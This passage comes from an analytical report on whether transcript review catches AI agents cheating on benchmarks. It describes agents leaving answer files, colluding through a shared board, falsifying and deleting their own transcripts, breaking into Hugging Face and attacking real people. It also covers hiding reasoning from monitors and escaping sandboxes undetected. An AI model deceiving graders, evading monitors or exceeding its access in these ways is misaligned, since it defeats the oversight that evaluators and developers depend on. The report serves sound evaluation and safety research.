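The case also shows why reviewers may need to compare transcripts. Of ForgeCode's 364 passing transcripts, 110 mention the file or the "project guidelines", and in many of them the contents look like ordinary advice about installing software, which would be unremarkable in a single transcript. Stein and colleagues became more suspicious when they compared results. They list twelve tasks on which the same model failed its one attempt in another harness, while ForgeCode passed at least some of its five attempts, including all five on nine of the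 tasks. But a single failed attempt is a weak baseline, and good installation advice could account for part of the difference.

This uncertainty affects the corrected score. Stein and colleagues calculated that ForgeCode's pass rate would fall from 81.8% to 71.7%, and its rank from first to fourteenth, if they replaced every run that mentioned the guidelines with the same model's result in another harness. This calculation treats all the guidelines as illegitimate help. Counting only the nine confirmed cases as failures would lower the pass rate to about 79.8%, since the 364 passes imply about 445 attempts. The pass rate without the leaked answers could lie anywhere between 71.7% and 79.8%, or even outside that range, because the contents of the guidelines are not always visible and people reviewed only some of the suspicious transcripts.

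Terminal-Bench accepted that something had gone wrong, but where Stein and colleagues attribute the answers to the developer, it attributes them to the agent. It says that ForgeCode's agent writes the guidelines file itself at the start of a run, and that in multiple instances the agent downloaded the solution from the internet and put it there. This is hard to reconcile with a passage from the file that Stein and colleagues reproduce, which describes an earlier attempt at the same task, its score of zero and the answer it should have given. But as far as Stein and colleagues know, nobody has published the files, and the transcripts alone don't establish who or what wrote them. Terminal-Bench changed the scores of the affected attempts to zero and did not say that it had removed the entry.

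Other developers had also given their agents improper help. OpenBlock had hidden solutions inside its agent's software, and apologized publicly after Terminal-Bench removed its entry. QuantFlow had uploaded each task's tests as part of its agent's setup, which it called an accident. Terminal-Bench removed that entry too, but invited QuantFlow to resubmit.

Until then, Terminal-Bench had relied on automatic checks for misconfigured submissions and on people reporting problems afterwards. It now requires transcripts for all passing attempts and has an AI reviewer check them. It gives a score of zero to any attempt that exploits a loophole and immediately removes any submission whose developer has tampered with the benchmark. Submitters can challenge the findings. The review should catch an agent whose transcript shows it downloading a solution, but it is less clear that it would catch a developer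 who supplies one through instructions that don't appear in the transcript, which is presumably one reason Terminal-Bench still asks the community for help.

Stein and colleagues looked for violations that show up only when many transcripts are read together. Their clearest examples are of misuse, in which a person splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests. For cheating, their method had less of an advantage over an AI reviewer that read one transcript at a time, and on one of their two test sets that reviewer often did as well or better. Even in the ForgeCode case, a careful reader could have spotted both confirmed patterns in single transcripts, and comparing transcripts mostly helped to show that the patterns were not isolated.

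### Does late discovery count against reading?

In nearly every one of these cases, somebody eventually looked at the transcripts and found the problem, but the evidence had been in the record for weeks or months while people relied on the results. The cases can therefore be interpreted as either a success or a failure of transcript review.

In most of these cases, reviewers had not already searched the same transcripts for the same kind of behavior and missed it, which would have supported the skeptic's conclusion most directly. CAISI had apparently not searched its old transcripts for cheating before. The Cybench audits covered different runs. SWE-bench's maintainers had read many transcripts, but the loophole may appear in few of those if only recent models used it.

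Two findings support the skeptic more directly. Anthropic's first search for cases of internet access missed a whole set of transcripts. And when Stein and colleagues gave the ForgeCode transcripts to three AI models, only Claude Opus 4.6 found both confirmed patterns. GPT-5.4 found one and GPT-5.4-mini found neither, so an auditor using GPT-5.4-mini could have published a review reporting no cheating in the same transcripts.

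The evidence was usually in the transcripts and usually easy to understand, but the reviewers who found it often had help. CAISI knew from other people's reports that agents might look at later changes to the code. Preparing material for METR led Anthropic to the transcripts it had missed. The first reviewer of a new benchmark or model has no such help, so the success of these later searches is a poor guide to how well a first review works.

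The harm from finding misconduct late also varies. Terminal-Bench could rescore ForgeCode's attempts, and anyone who still has the transcripts of an old benchmark run can correct its score, but nobody could take back the tip to the Philadelphia police. There is therefore a good argument for keeping benchmark transcripts and searching them again whenever someone discovers a new way to cheat, even if the first review found no cheating. When an agent's actions affect other people, finding them later is a much poorer substitute for noticing them at the time.

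### The cases nobody has found

People found most of the cases above by searching transcripts, so it is risky to infer much from the fact that the evidence was usually in the transcripts. Suppose agents cheat in 100 attempts and leave clear evidence in the transcripts of 40. If reviewers eventually find 30 of those 40 and none of the other 60, every known case will have clear evidence, even though most of the cheating left none. The same problem affects the delays. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, but the known delays don't include any incidents it still hasn't found.

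The selection can also make review look less reliable than it is. A second look that overturns a clean result gets attention, while one that confirms it may go unpublished or get a single line in an appendix. Stein and colleagues read about 900 successful transcripts from the six other Terminal-Bench entries and found only the one failed attempt. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts turned up no further incidents as serious as the four it knew about. These second looks can miss cheating too, but any estimate of how often clean reviews turn out to be wrong should include them. Four discoveries can't provide that estimate, because nobody knows how many clean reviews there were or how many have been checked again.

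Evidence from outside the transcripts would help, because it could reveal cases that reviewers missed. Such evidence existed in Philadelphia, where the police had their own copy of the tip, dated July 18. But it was in spam, and nothing in the text that Anthropic quotes would have shown them that an AI model wrote it.

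## Actions the transcript does not record

In most of the cases above, the harness recorded the cheating. Agents also routinely take actions the harness does not record, usually for innocent reasons.

### How a transcript gets written

A harness builds a transcript by repeating the kind of exchange seen in the calendar example. In more detail:

1. It puts together everything the model will see, including the instructions, the attempt so far and any files or notes of its own, and sends this to the model.
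2. The model returns text. This usually includes a request to run a command, and it may include reasoning, if the model's provider releases that in readable form. The harness stores the text.
3. The harness passes the command to a container, a sealed-off software environment with its own files, and the command runs there.
4. The container sends back whatever the command printed. The harness may shorten this before storing it and showing it to the model.
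5. The loop starts again, until the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

Kirgis and colleagues add that an attempt may branch into several agents working at once, and warn that assembling a faithful record is not trivial.

What happens at step 3 therefore enters the transcript only as far as the command prints it.

### Where actions drop out

Transcripts probably most often miss actions that happen inside a script, a file of commands that an agent runs with a single request. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) compared transcripts with a record kept by the operating system. In one run, an agent had to pick out the invented references in a bibliography, and it wrote a short script to look up titles in an online register of publications. The transcript shows one action, while the system record shows 35 connections to the register, for seven titles.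 Those lookups were harmless, but a script that also opened the answer key without printing anything would appear in the transcript as the same single action.

Shortened output leaves another gap. In the same run, the agent printed a file of more than 1,500 lines, noticed that the output had been cut, and asked for less. A reviewer who reads a shortened copy may not know what the missing lines contained. *Auditable Agents* (2026) measures separately whether an action appears in the record and whether the record keeps enough detail to reconstruct it. A log that shows a database query was made but omits the query's text and result does well on the first measure and badly on the second.

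Agents can also start a program in the background and move on. The transcript contains the command that started the program, but not what the program did an hour later.

A crash or a reset can leave a transcript incomplete. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a system that logs a request to a ticket service. The service creates the ticket, but the process handling the request dies before it can log the result, so the log shows only an unanswered request. A container reset returns the container to an earlier state, and in some set-ups it also wipes the recent part of the transcript and of the agent's own memory. Any changes the agent made to outside systems during that time remain.

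Other gaps arise because a transcript covers only one attempt. If an earlier agent left an answer in shared storage, a later agent's transcript records that the later agent opened the file, but not how the file got there. If two agents exchange messages, each transcript contains only one side of the conversation.

Finally, the harness can change the model's input without recording the change, as ForgeCode's did with its guidelines. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a test set-up that deals with several of these gaps. It stores the complete text sent to the model at each step, records every change to files in the workspace, and gives each run a fresh workspace so nothing carries over between runs.

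### The July 2026 incident

Most of these gaps appeared together in July 2026, in the best-studied case of agents cheating on a large scale. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an internal research model and other models. Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of them have never been solved by any model.

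OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart, but the agents found a way to leave each other messages through a shared internal service and used it to work on cheating together. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into parts of its production systems.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigate at its offices for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings without solving the tasks. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had got the strings, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn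 how the scorer worked.

The agents were wrong about the scorer, since OpenAI ran no such check. But their mistake gave them a strong reason to interfere with their own transcripts, so the incident is a hard test of transcript review and may not be typical.

### How much of the activity the transcripts contained

The investigators began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, they sampled 100 messages from the board and tried to trace them to the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched harder and traced six. It then tried the same with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them to the set. The true share was probably a little higher, perhaps 30%. So even a careful review of these transcripts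 would have missed most of what agents wrote about the attack.

OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that had used the board. With the earlier ones, this made about 1,300, all with the model's raw reasoning. The investigators drew a new sample of 100 messages, leaving out files, and had AI analysts look for the exact action that wrote each one. They found:

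- the agent and the action for 93 messages
- the agent but not the action for six
- neither for one

(Their detailed table lists seven messages in the middle group, so one of the figures must be off by one.)

The gaps described above explain the near misses. Three messages came after the writer's transcript had ended. A background program wrote one of these about three and a half hours later, and the transcript contained the command that started the program. A single agent wrote two more during a period that a container reset later erased. In its reasoning afterwards, the agent mentions seeing messages that it did not remember sending.

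Wijk and colleagues concluded that their data included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but only a bit over 90% of the activity itself. When a review finds no cheating, the lower figure matters more because it caps the detection rate.

Both estimates are uncertain. A sample in which 93 of 100 messages are found is compatible with a true share from about 86% to 97%. The estimates also cover only messages on one board. The same storage held about 18.8 million other entries. Based on a sample, the investigators believe more than 90% of these concerned cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Some may well have come from agents outside the 1,300 transcripts.

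It is also unsafe to assume that the missing tenth is a random sample. Some agents seem to have crashed their own runs while experimenting with ways to alter their transcripts, and the investigators saw weak evidence that these experiments caused some of the resets. If misconduct tends to cut records short, it is more common in the missing part than in the rest.

The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, only approximate start and end times. This makes it hard to match a transcript with a network log or with another agent's transcript. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest error was about nine hours.

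### Falsified records, and the search for more

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents had falsified the record of some tool calls. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They also looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but said they could not rule it out.

The strength of this negative finding depends on how good the falsification would have been. Imperfect falsification would probably have left evidence, because agents had to take visible steps to prepare it and often discussed it in their reasoning. But the search was far from reliable. An earlier search for deception found none of the falsified records, and the later search, designed to find them, missed several cases that the investigators knew about. The investigators expect the true number to be somewhat higher than 96.

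Perfect falsification would leave no trace in the transcript, so finding nothing there does not make it less likely to have happened. The investigators had to rely on two other arguments against it. First, the crude tests they saw were far from perfect falsification, so they would have expected to see some intermediate attempts if an agent had achieved it. Second, agents eagerly shared their discoveries on the board, and the investigators saw no message there announcing such a success, although they did not search thoroughly.

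These arguments seem fairly strong for the period under investigation, which ended on July 13. If hundreds of agents had learned to hide their actions completely, there would almost certainly be evidence of it on the board. The arguments are weaker against a single agent that learned to do this and told nobody, and they don't apply after July 13, when agents gained more access to OpenAI's systems. So the finding supports the claim that subtle falsification was rare in these transcripts, but not that there was none.

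Some agents also tried to delete earlier parts of their transcripts. The investigators saw no sign that any had succeeded by July 13, but they point out that a successful deletion could have removed the evidence that it happened. Their confidence that none succeeded comes mostly from the agents' long history of failures.

OpenAI's report states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues, who had not seen that report before both came out, found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different logs or different runs, but neither report establishes whether they do. If OpenAI has a separate log that the agents could not affect, it could compare that log with the 1,300 transcripts to find out how many records were false.

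### The monitoring that was not running

OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' reasoning, but mostly on internal coding agents and not on these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed what they were doing, but OpenAI revised the system after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

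The alerts that OpenAI describes came from records other than transcripts. On June 27, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and an earlier message board, and decided they did not need to stop the run. On July 5, an alert followed a breakdown of the shared service. On July 19, the security tool flagged unusual requests to a system that controls access. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, lists as one of the main revelations that OpenAI learned of the break-in only about a week after it happened.

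Records outside the agents' transcripts raised the alarm and connected the two companies. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. The transcripts could have revealed all this earlier, so the delay was due more to a failure to read them than to a failure to record the agents' actions.

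### Does most cheating leave a trace anyway?

Ordinary cheating usually does appear in the transcript. In reviewing its models' training, OpenAI found that the vast majority of cheating involved finding answers on public websites or in version histories, which agents usually do with recorded commands. Even in July, when agents were trying to falsify their records, the investigators could trace 93 of 100 messages to the exact action. OpenAI also describes the models as "highly explicit" in their reasoning about deceiving the grader.

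This reply is mostly right for the kinds of cheating that evaluators already know. An evaluator can learn a lot from transcripts alone about whether agents often look up answers online. The reply gives little evidence about other kinds, since reviewers found most of the known cases by reading transcripts. Cheating can go unrecorded without any skill or intent to deceive. For example, a script that searches a whole folder for useful code may read the reference solution without printing any line that would show this to the script's author or the reviewer.

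### Records that would settle it

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that a transcript alone cannot establish that it is complete. Suppose two possible histories have identical transcripts. In one, the agent did only what the transcript shows. In the other, it also did something forbidden that was not recorded. Anyone judging from the transcript alone must reach the same verdict on both, and "nothing forbidden happened" would be false for the second. A method that never makes this mistake must therefore leave the question undecided.

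Digital signatures don't reveal missing actions, because they protect only the entries that exist. In Zhao's example, a company's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail server shows four. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that a harness kept about itself. A cryptographic seal on that log caught none of them, while a log kept outside the harness caught all 28.

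This standard is stricter than evaluators need if they claim only that cheating is rare. Zhao's proof is too lenient in another respect, because it assumes that agents omit actions but never record actions they did not take, whereas the agents in July did both.

To settle whether a transcript is complete, an evaluator has to compare it with records that the agent can't write or change:

| Missing from the transcript | Record that would show it |
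|---|---|
| Files that a script read or changed | File-system log, kept outside the container |
| Servers that a script contacted | Network log, kept outside the container |
| Programs left running in the background | Host log of every program that starts or stops |
| Activity before a container reset | Any of these logs, if the reset does not erase it |
| Files left by an earlier run | Copy of the file system as the run begins |
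| Messages between agents | Log of each service that the agents share |
| Text added by the harness | Exact request sent to the model |
| True version of a falsified tool call | Host log, compared with what the model asked for |

The comparison has to establish both that each tool call in the transcript has a counterpart in the host log and that each file or connection in the outside logs traces back to something in the transcript. The investigators did part of this when they traced messages, which worked because the shared service had stored the messages separately.

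Logs of the programs an agent runs, the files it opens and the network connections it makes are practical to collect. Bühler and colleagues recorded them on 77 tasks and found no significant slowdown. In 7% of the tasks that an agent passed on all three tries, it had read the benchmark's grading files. The researchers compared their logs with the benchmark's tests rather than with a transcript review, so some of those reads may also have been visible in the transcripts.

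Outside records can also have gaps. If an agent reaches the internet through a service it is allowed to use, a network log at the container may show only permitted traffic, so the evaluator needs that service's log as well. The agents also must not have access to the recording system. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were able to read secrets that included credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. This access doesn't show that the agents altered the tool's records, but an evaluator could no longer assume that the records were independent of the agents. OpenAI has since been adding sensors on the host machines.

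Even a complete record of an agent's actions does not establish their purpose. *AgentSight* (2025) points out that tools that monitor the operating system record every call but cannot distinguish a harmless task from a malicious one, while tools that log the model's text record evidence of purpose but not every call. A host log can establish that an agent opened the file containing the answers, but a reviewer usually has to read what the model wrote to judge whether the agent went looking for them or used what it found.

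## Whether written reasoning reveals cheating

Written reasoning gives clues to an agent's purpose, and it also makes many clean reviews feel convincing. The reviewer has read many pages of the agent working through a problem in plain English, and nothing in them suggests a shortcut. How strongly this counts as evidence against cheating depends on how often a model that cheats writes about it.

### Why a model can leave things out

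Reasoning is faithful if it accurately describes what led the model to its answer or action. Suppose the agent in the calendar task has seen the repaired function in a newer release. It then writes that century years need a special rule, and adds one. Everything it wrote is true, but the reasoning is unfaithful because it doesn't mention that the rule came from the newer release.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes each token with a forward pass, a calculation through all its layers. Later passes can use the internal results of earlier ones, even if those results never appear as text. The written reasoning works like scratch paper, which the model needs when a problem takes more consecutive steps than it can carry out internally. Most people need paper to multiply two four-digit numbers, but not to copy an answer they can see. Training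 also gives the model little reason to write everything down, because reinforcement learning usually rewards the result, so an incomplete account gets the same reward as a full one.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, deliberately chose shortcuts simple enough for a model to work out in a single forward pass. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model, in three settings that rewarded bad behavior. In one, the model earned reward for agreeing with users' delusions, but only if the user's history showed that they trusted AI. The model learned to do this, and its reasoning rarely mentioned why it agreed with some users and contradicted others. They argue that a model can take shortcuts this simple without writing out its reasoning, so whether it mentions them depends on its propensity to do so.

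Unfaithful reasoning can still reveal cheating. For example, a reviewer might notice that the calendar agent wrote the correct line before opening the function. Researchers call how well an observer can work out what a model is doing, from its reasoning or anything else it produces, monitorability. For finding cheating, monitorability matters more than strict faithfulness.

### Admissions and silence

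Reviewers treat an admission of cheating in an agent's written reasoning as evidence that it cheated, and the lack of one as evidence of honesty. These inferences depend on different quantities, so one can be strong while the other is nearly worthless.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents cheat in 10% of attempts and mention it in 60% of those attempts. Suppose also that 1% of honest attempts contain a passage that reads like an admission. An attempt with such a passage then has an 87% chance of involving cheating, and an attempt without one has a 4% chance. Now suppose that a newer model mentions its cheating only 25% of the time. A passage that reads like an admission still raises the probability of cheating to 74%, but the absence of one lowers it only from 10% to about 8%, so a reviewer who finds no such passage has learned very little.

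Reviewers can also check an admission against the tool calls, and they need to because a model may consider cheating without doing it. AISI published passages in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview considered whether an action would break the rules. The model then held back in some passages and went ahead in others. Candid reasoning can also expose things that the agent's other output conceals. In separate tests for sabotage, AISI found Mythos Preview significantly more likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to produce output that was misleading when compared with its own reasoning. The testers could detect this only because they had access to the reasoning.

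An excuse in a model's written reasoning deserves less trust than an admission. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently used invalid justifications to conclude that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A reviewer who accepted the written explanation would have recorded an honest misunderstanding. Anthropic had made a similar mistake about its own incidents that summer by relying on what Claude said it believed.

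### What researchers found in 2025

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested the faithfulness of models' reasoning on multiple-choice questions. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer, for instance in what looked like the question's metadata. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had probably caused the change, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. On average across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

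They also trained models in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned the reward. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in most of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. This is close to the worst possible result for someone who reads reasoning to rule out cheating. However, the shortcut was about as easy as possible, because the model only had to read the answer and repeat it.

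Written reasoning revealed cheating much more often on harder tasks. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) studied an OpenAI reasoning model during its training on programming tasks. The model had learned ways to make tests pass without writing the code they were meant to check, and it often stated its plan outright in its reasoning. An AI reviewer that read the reasoning as well as the actions caught 95% of this cheating, while one that read only the actions caught 60%.

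The researchers then tried to stop the cheating by training the model with a penalty for reasoning that the reviewer flagged. This stopped some of the cheating. But with enough of this training, the model still cheated at a high rate and no longer wrote about it, so the reviewer lost most of its ability to detect it.

METR reconciled much of this evidence in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It repeated the hint experiments but made some hints hard to use, so the model had to work to extract the answer. Models almost always did that work in their written reasoning, where a reader could see it. When the hints were easy, models often didn't acknowledge using them, as Chen and colleagues had found, but the reasoning frequently contained enough other clues for a careful reader to tell. The low acknowledgment rates in the hint experiments are therefore a poor guide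 to how often a model could hide a complicated scheme, though they may be a fair guide for simple ones.

By the end of 2025, the prevailing view of monitoring models' written reasoning was cautiously favorable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended investing in the method alongside others, but warned that it misses some misbehavior and may be fragile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading reasoning can be far more effective than reading actions and outputs alone. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025), found that most models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and more so when they reasoned for longer.

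### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026 Google disclosed that it had, by accident, run something like Baker's second experiment. While training a model, it penalized shortcuts, and the penalty also reached what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the relevant passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). To estimate the effect, Google analyzed a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of that run:

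- terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning
- features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more frequent
- the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%

As training went on in this run, the model took more shortcuts but mentioned them less and less in its reasoning. Anyone who read only the reasoning would naturally have concluded that training was correcting the behavior. The 61% and the 26% come from different parts of the record, and only someone who also examined the solutions could have seen that they were moving in opposite directions.

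The figures also allow a rough estimate of what a perfect reader of the reasoning would have missed. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in some period at the start, and that the number grew in line with the features Google measured:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Unmentioned shortcuts quadruple, and a review of the reasoning could detect at most 64% of shortcuts, down from 89%. Mentioned shortcuts fall by only about a tenth, far less than 61%. Presumably the model also wrote less about each shortcut, reducing a discussion to a phrase. If so, the change would have misled a reviewer who skimmed or searched for keywords more than one who read every line.

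This is one small run, and Google could count unmentioned shortcuts only when it detected them from other signs. But in a comparable run where Google had hidden the model's thoughts, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is a much more likely cause than training in general.

When a model's written reasoning doesn't mention cheating, the model may be honest, or training may have unintentionally taught it to stop mentioning what it does. Reviewers often can't tell which from the transcript alone, so the model's training history is also evidence.

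### Newer models need the scratch paper less

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, describes the properties that make it possible to catch a model cheating by reading its reasoning. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of these properties are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 gives the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

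AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any steps, rating difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take the student about 40 minutes. No model that AISI had tested before got beyond about six. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a similar result on a wider set of tasks, including puzzles that take many consecutive steps, and puts Astra's time horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is imprecise because Astra came close to solving the whole test set. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

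AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI has no data on how often models leave things out unprompted. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any other current model, but nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark that measures such control did not yet exist.

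The developers' results agree with AISI's. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied what drives these two abilities. Models can do more without written steps if they are better at predicting text before any further training, or if their architecture is changed in certain ways. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies, but expects models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. Its system card for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did.

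A detection rate measured on 2025 models, such as Baker's 95%, therefore probably overstates what the same method would achieve now. These findings don't show that Astra cheats more or that it hides anything on purpose.

### Awareness of being tested

Models' written reasoning also shows that they often suspect they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote markedly less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching. Transcripts may therefore contain the least reasoning when the model expects someone to read them.

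If agents solved a benchmark honestly because they suspected that somebody was checking, the scores are still valid. But the broader claim that the model does not cheat also covers ordinary use, where the model may not expect a reviewer. To support that claim with a clean review of the benchmark transcripts, an evaluator has to assume that the model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested.

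A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) separates awareness, which a model may or may not put into words, from "evaluation invariance", which means that the model behaves consistently whatever it believes about being tested. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states to look for awareness that affected a substantive choice, and found it in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% figure is lower than AISI's 96% partly because it counts only awareness that affected a choice, and partly because the tests were different. cheema criticizes Anthropic's system card for offering little to no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

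An evaluator would need those numbers, but they are hard to get by comparing runs in which the model considered that it might be in a test with runs in which it didn't. At 96%, only four runs in a hundred are in the second group, and even in those four the model may have suspected a test without writing it down.

A model's belief that it is being tested can make its behavior look worse than it is, as well as better. Mythos 5 attacked real people while reasoning that they were simulated, and someone could disregard the attack on the grounds that a model convinced the people were real would have stopped. Järviniemi and colleagues instead recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the reasoning mentions a simulation, because the model's stated belief was so poorly connected to what it did. There is no similar reason to trust good behavior in a test, so this problem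 weakens a clean result more than a finding of misconduct.

### When the work has to happen on the page

One good argument for reading transcripts is that cheating that would badly mislead an evaluator is often difficult. An agent may have to explore its surroundings, try several routes and keep track of what failed, which takes far more consecutive steps than it can do without writing. Agents can also act only through tool calls, such as reading a file or fetching a web page, and these calls show what they did even if their written reasoning omits or misdescribes it.

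Much of the evidence supports this. METR's hints were difficult enough that models had to write out their work. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents had strong reasons to hide their plans but still discussed them openly. The models AISI tested couldn't keep specified content out of very long reasoning, and AISI considers monitoring useful when misbehavior is hard to hide or takes extended reasoning.

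The reply is weaker for cheats that need little planning, which include most of the ones evaluators have caught. Looking up a published solution takes one search, and reading a later fix in a project's version history takes one command. A person could plan either in a few seconds, so no current model needs written reasoning to do it. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much to reason before each action, and AISI found that it rarely produced any reasoning for the specific action that counted as cheating. The agents that announced they were going to fetch a Cybench solution therefore didn't need to say so, and their announcements made them easier to find.

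Reviewers have to detect these simple cheats from the tool calls, which usually reveal a downloaded solution but are less reliable when the cheating resembles ordinary work. Baker's reviewer caught only 60% of cheating from actions alone. AISI tested a monitor that had access to a model's actions but not its reasoning. In the simulation, models tried to escape a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, while earlier models had stayed below 15%. A newer model that AISI identifies only by a code name did so in 32%.

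AISI's 45% figure comes from testing a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, and it excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. If the model refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs in the weakest one. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, as the defenders of reading would predict. But the experiment shows that tool calls are not a dependable substitute when the reasoning is missing or uninformative.

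Cheating that is simple and looks ordinary remains the hardest to catch. The calendar agent might check the version history for a legitimate reason, see the repair there and use it. In another of Biddulph and Carroll's settings, the model had to build a chain of linked words and then list every possible flaw in its own answer, and an AI scorer read the whole response. The model could get a higher score by leaving flaws off the list. This takes no planning and no tool call, so a reviewer has only the answer itself to go on.

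### Measuring it for one model

To treat the lack of an admission in a model's reasoning as evidence that it didn't cheat, an evaluator needs to know how often that model's reasoning reveals that kind of cheating when it happens. The cases used to measure this have to be found without relying on the reasoning, because cases found through admissions will always make the model look candid.

The hint experiments suggest how to measure this with agents. An evaluator could leave a wrong answer within reach, such as a calendar repair with an unusual but harmless error, and set the scorer to accept it. An agent that submits the same error almost certainly copied it. The evaluator should not instruct the agents to cheat or hide anything. Suppose that 200 attempts contain the planted error and the reasoning reveals the copying in 150 of them. The evaluator can then estimate that the model's reasoning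 reveals copying about 75% of the time, plus or minus six or seven percentage points, and use that estimate in Bayes' rule instead of a guess.

Three further comparisons would make the number more useful. Running the same tasks with written reasoning switched off would show whether the cheat needs it at all. If agents copy just as often without it, then nothing forces them to mention it when it is on, and the 75% could drop after the next round of training. Telling some agents that a monitor will read their work, and others nothing, would show how far the figure depends on an audience. And a design that METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes compares the share of bad runs that escape a monitor when it can see the reasoning with the share that escape when it can't, which gives the value of the reasoning over and above the actions. (Whether AI reviewers always do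 better with it is a separate question.)

Such a measurement holds only for the model and the kind of cheating the evaluator tested. It also requires the model's full reasoning, which outsiders don't always get. AISI, for example, had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of reasoning because it lacked access. The developer would also have to disclose whether any penalty affected the reasoning during training, since Google's figures changed so much within a single run. And a model that considers the possibility of a test in 96% of runs may well recognize a planted answer as bait. An evaluator can reduce this risk by planting answers in tasks taken from real use, but can't rule it out by reading what the model wrote, because the model may recognize the bait without mentioning it.

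## How often human and AI reviewers miss cheating

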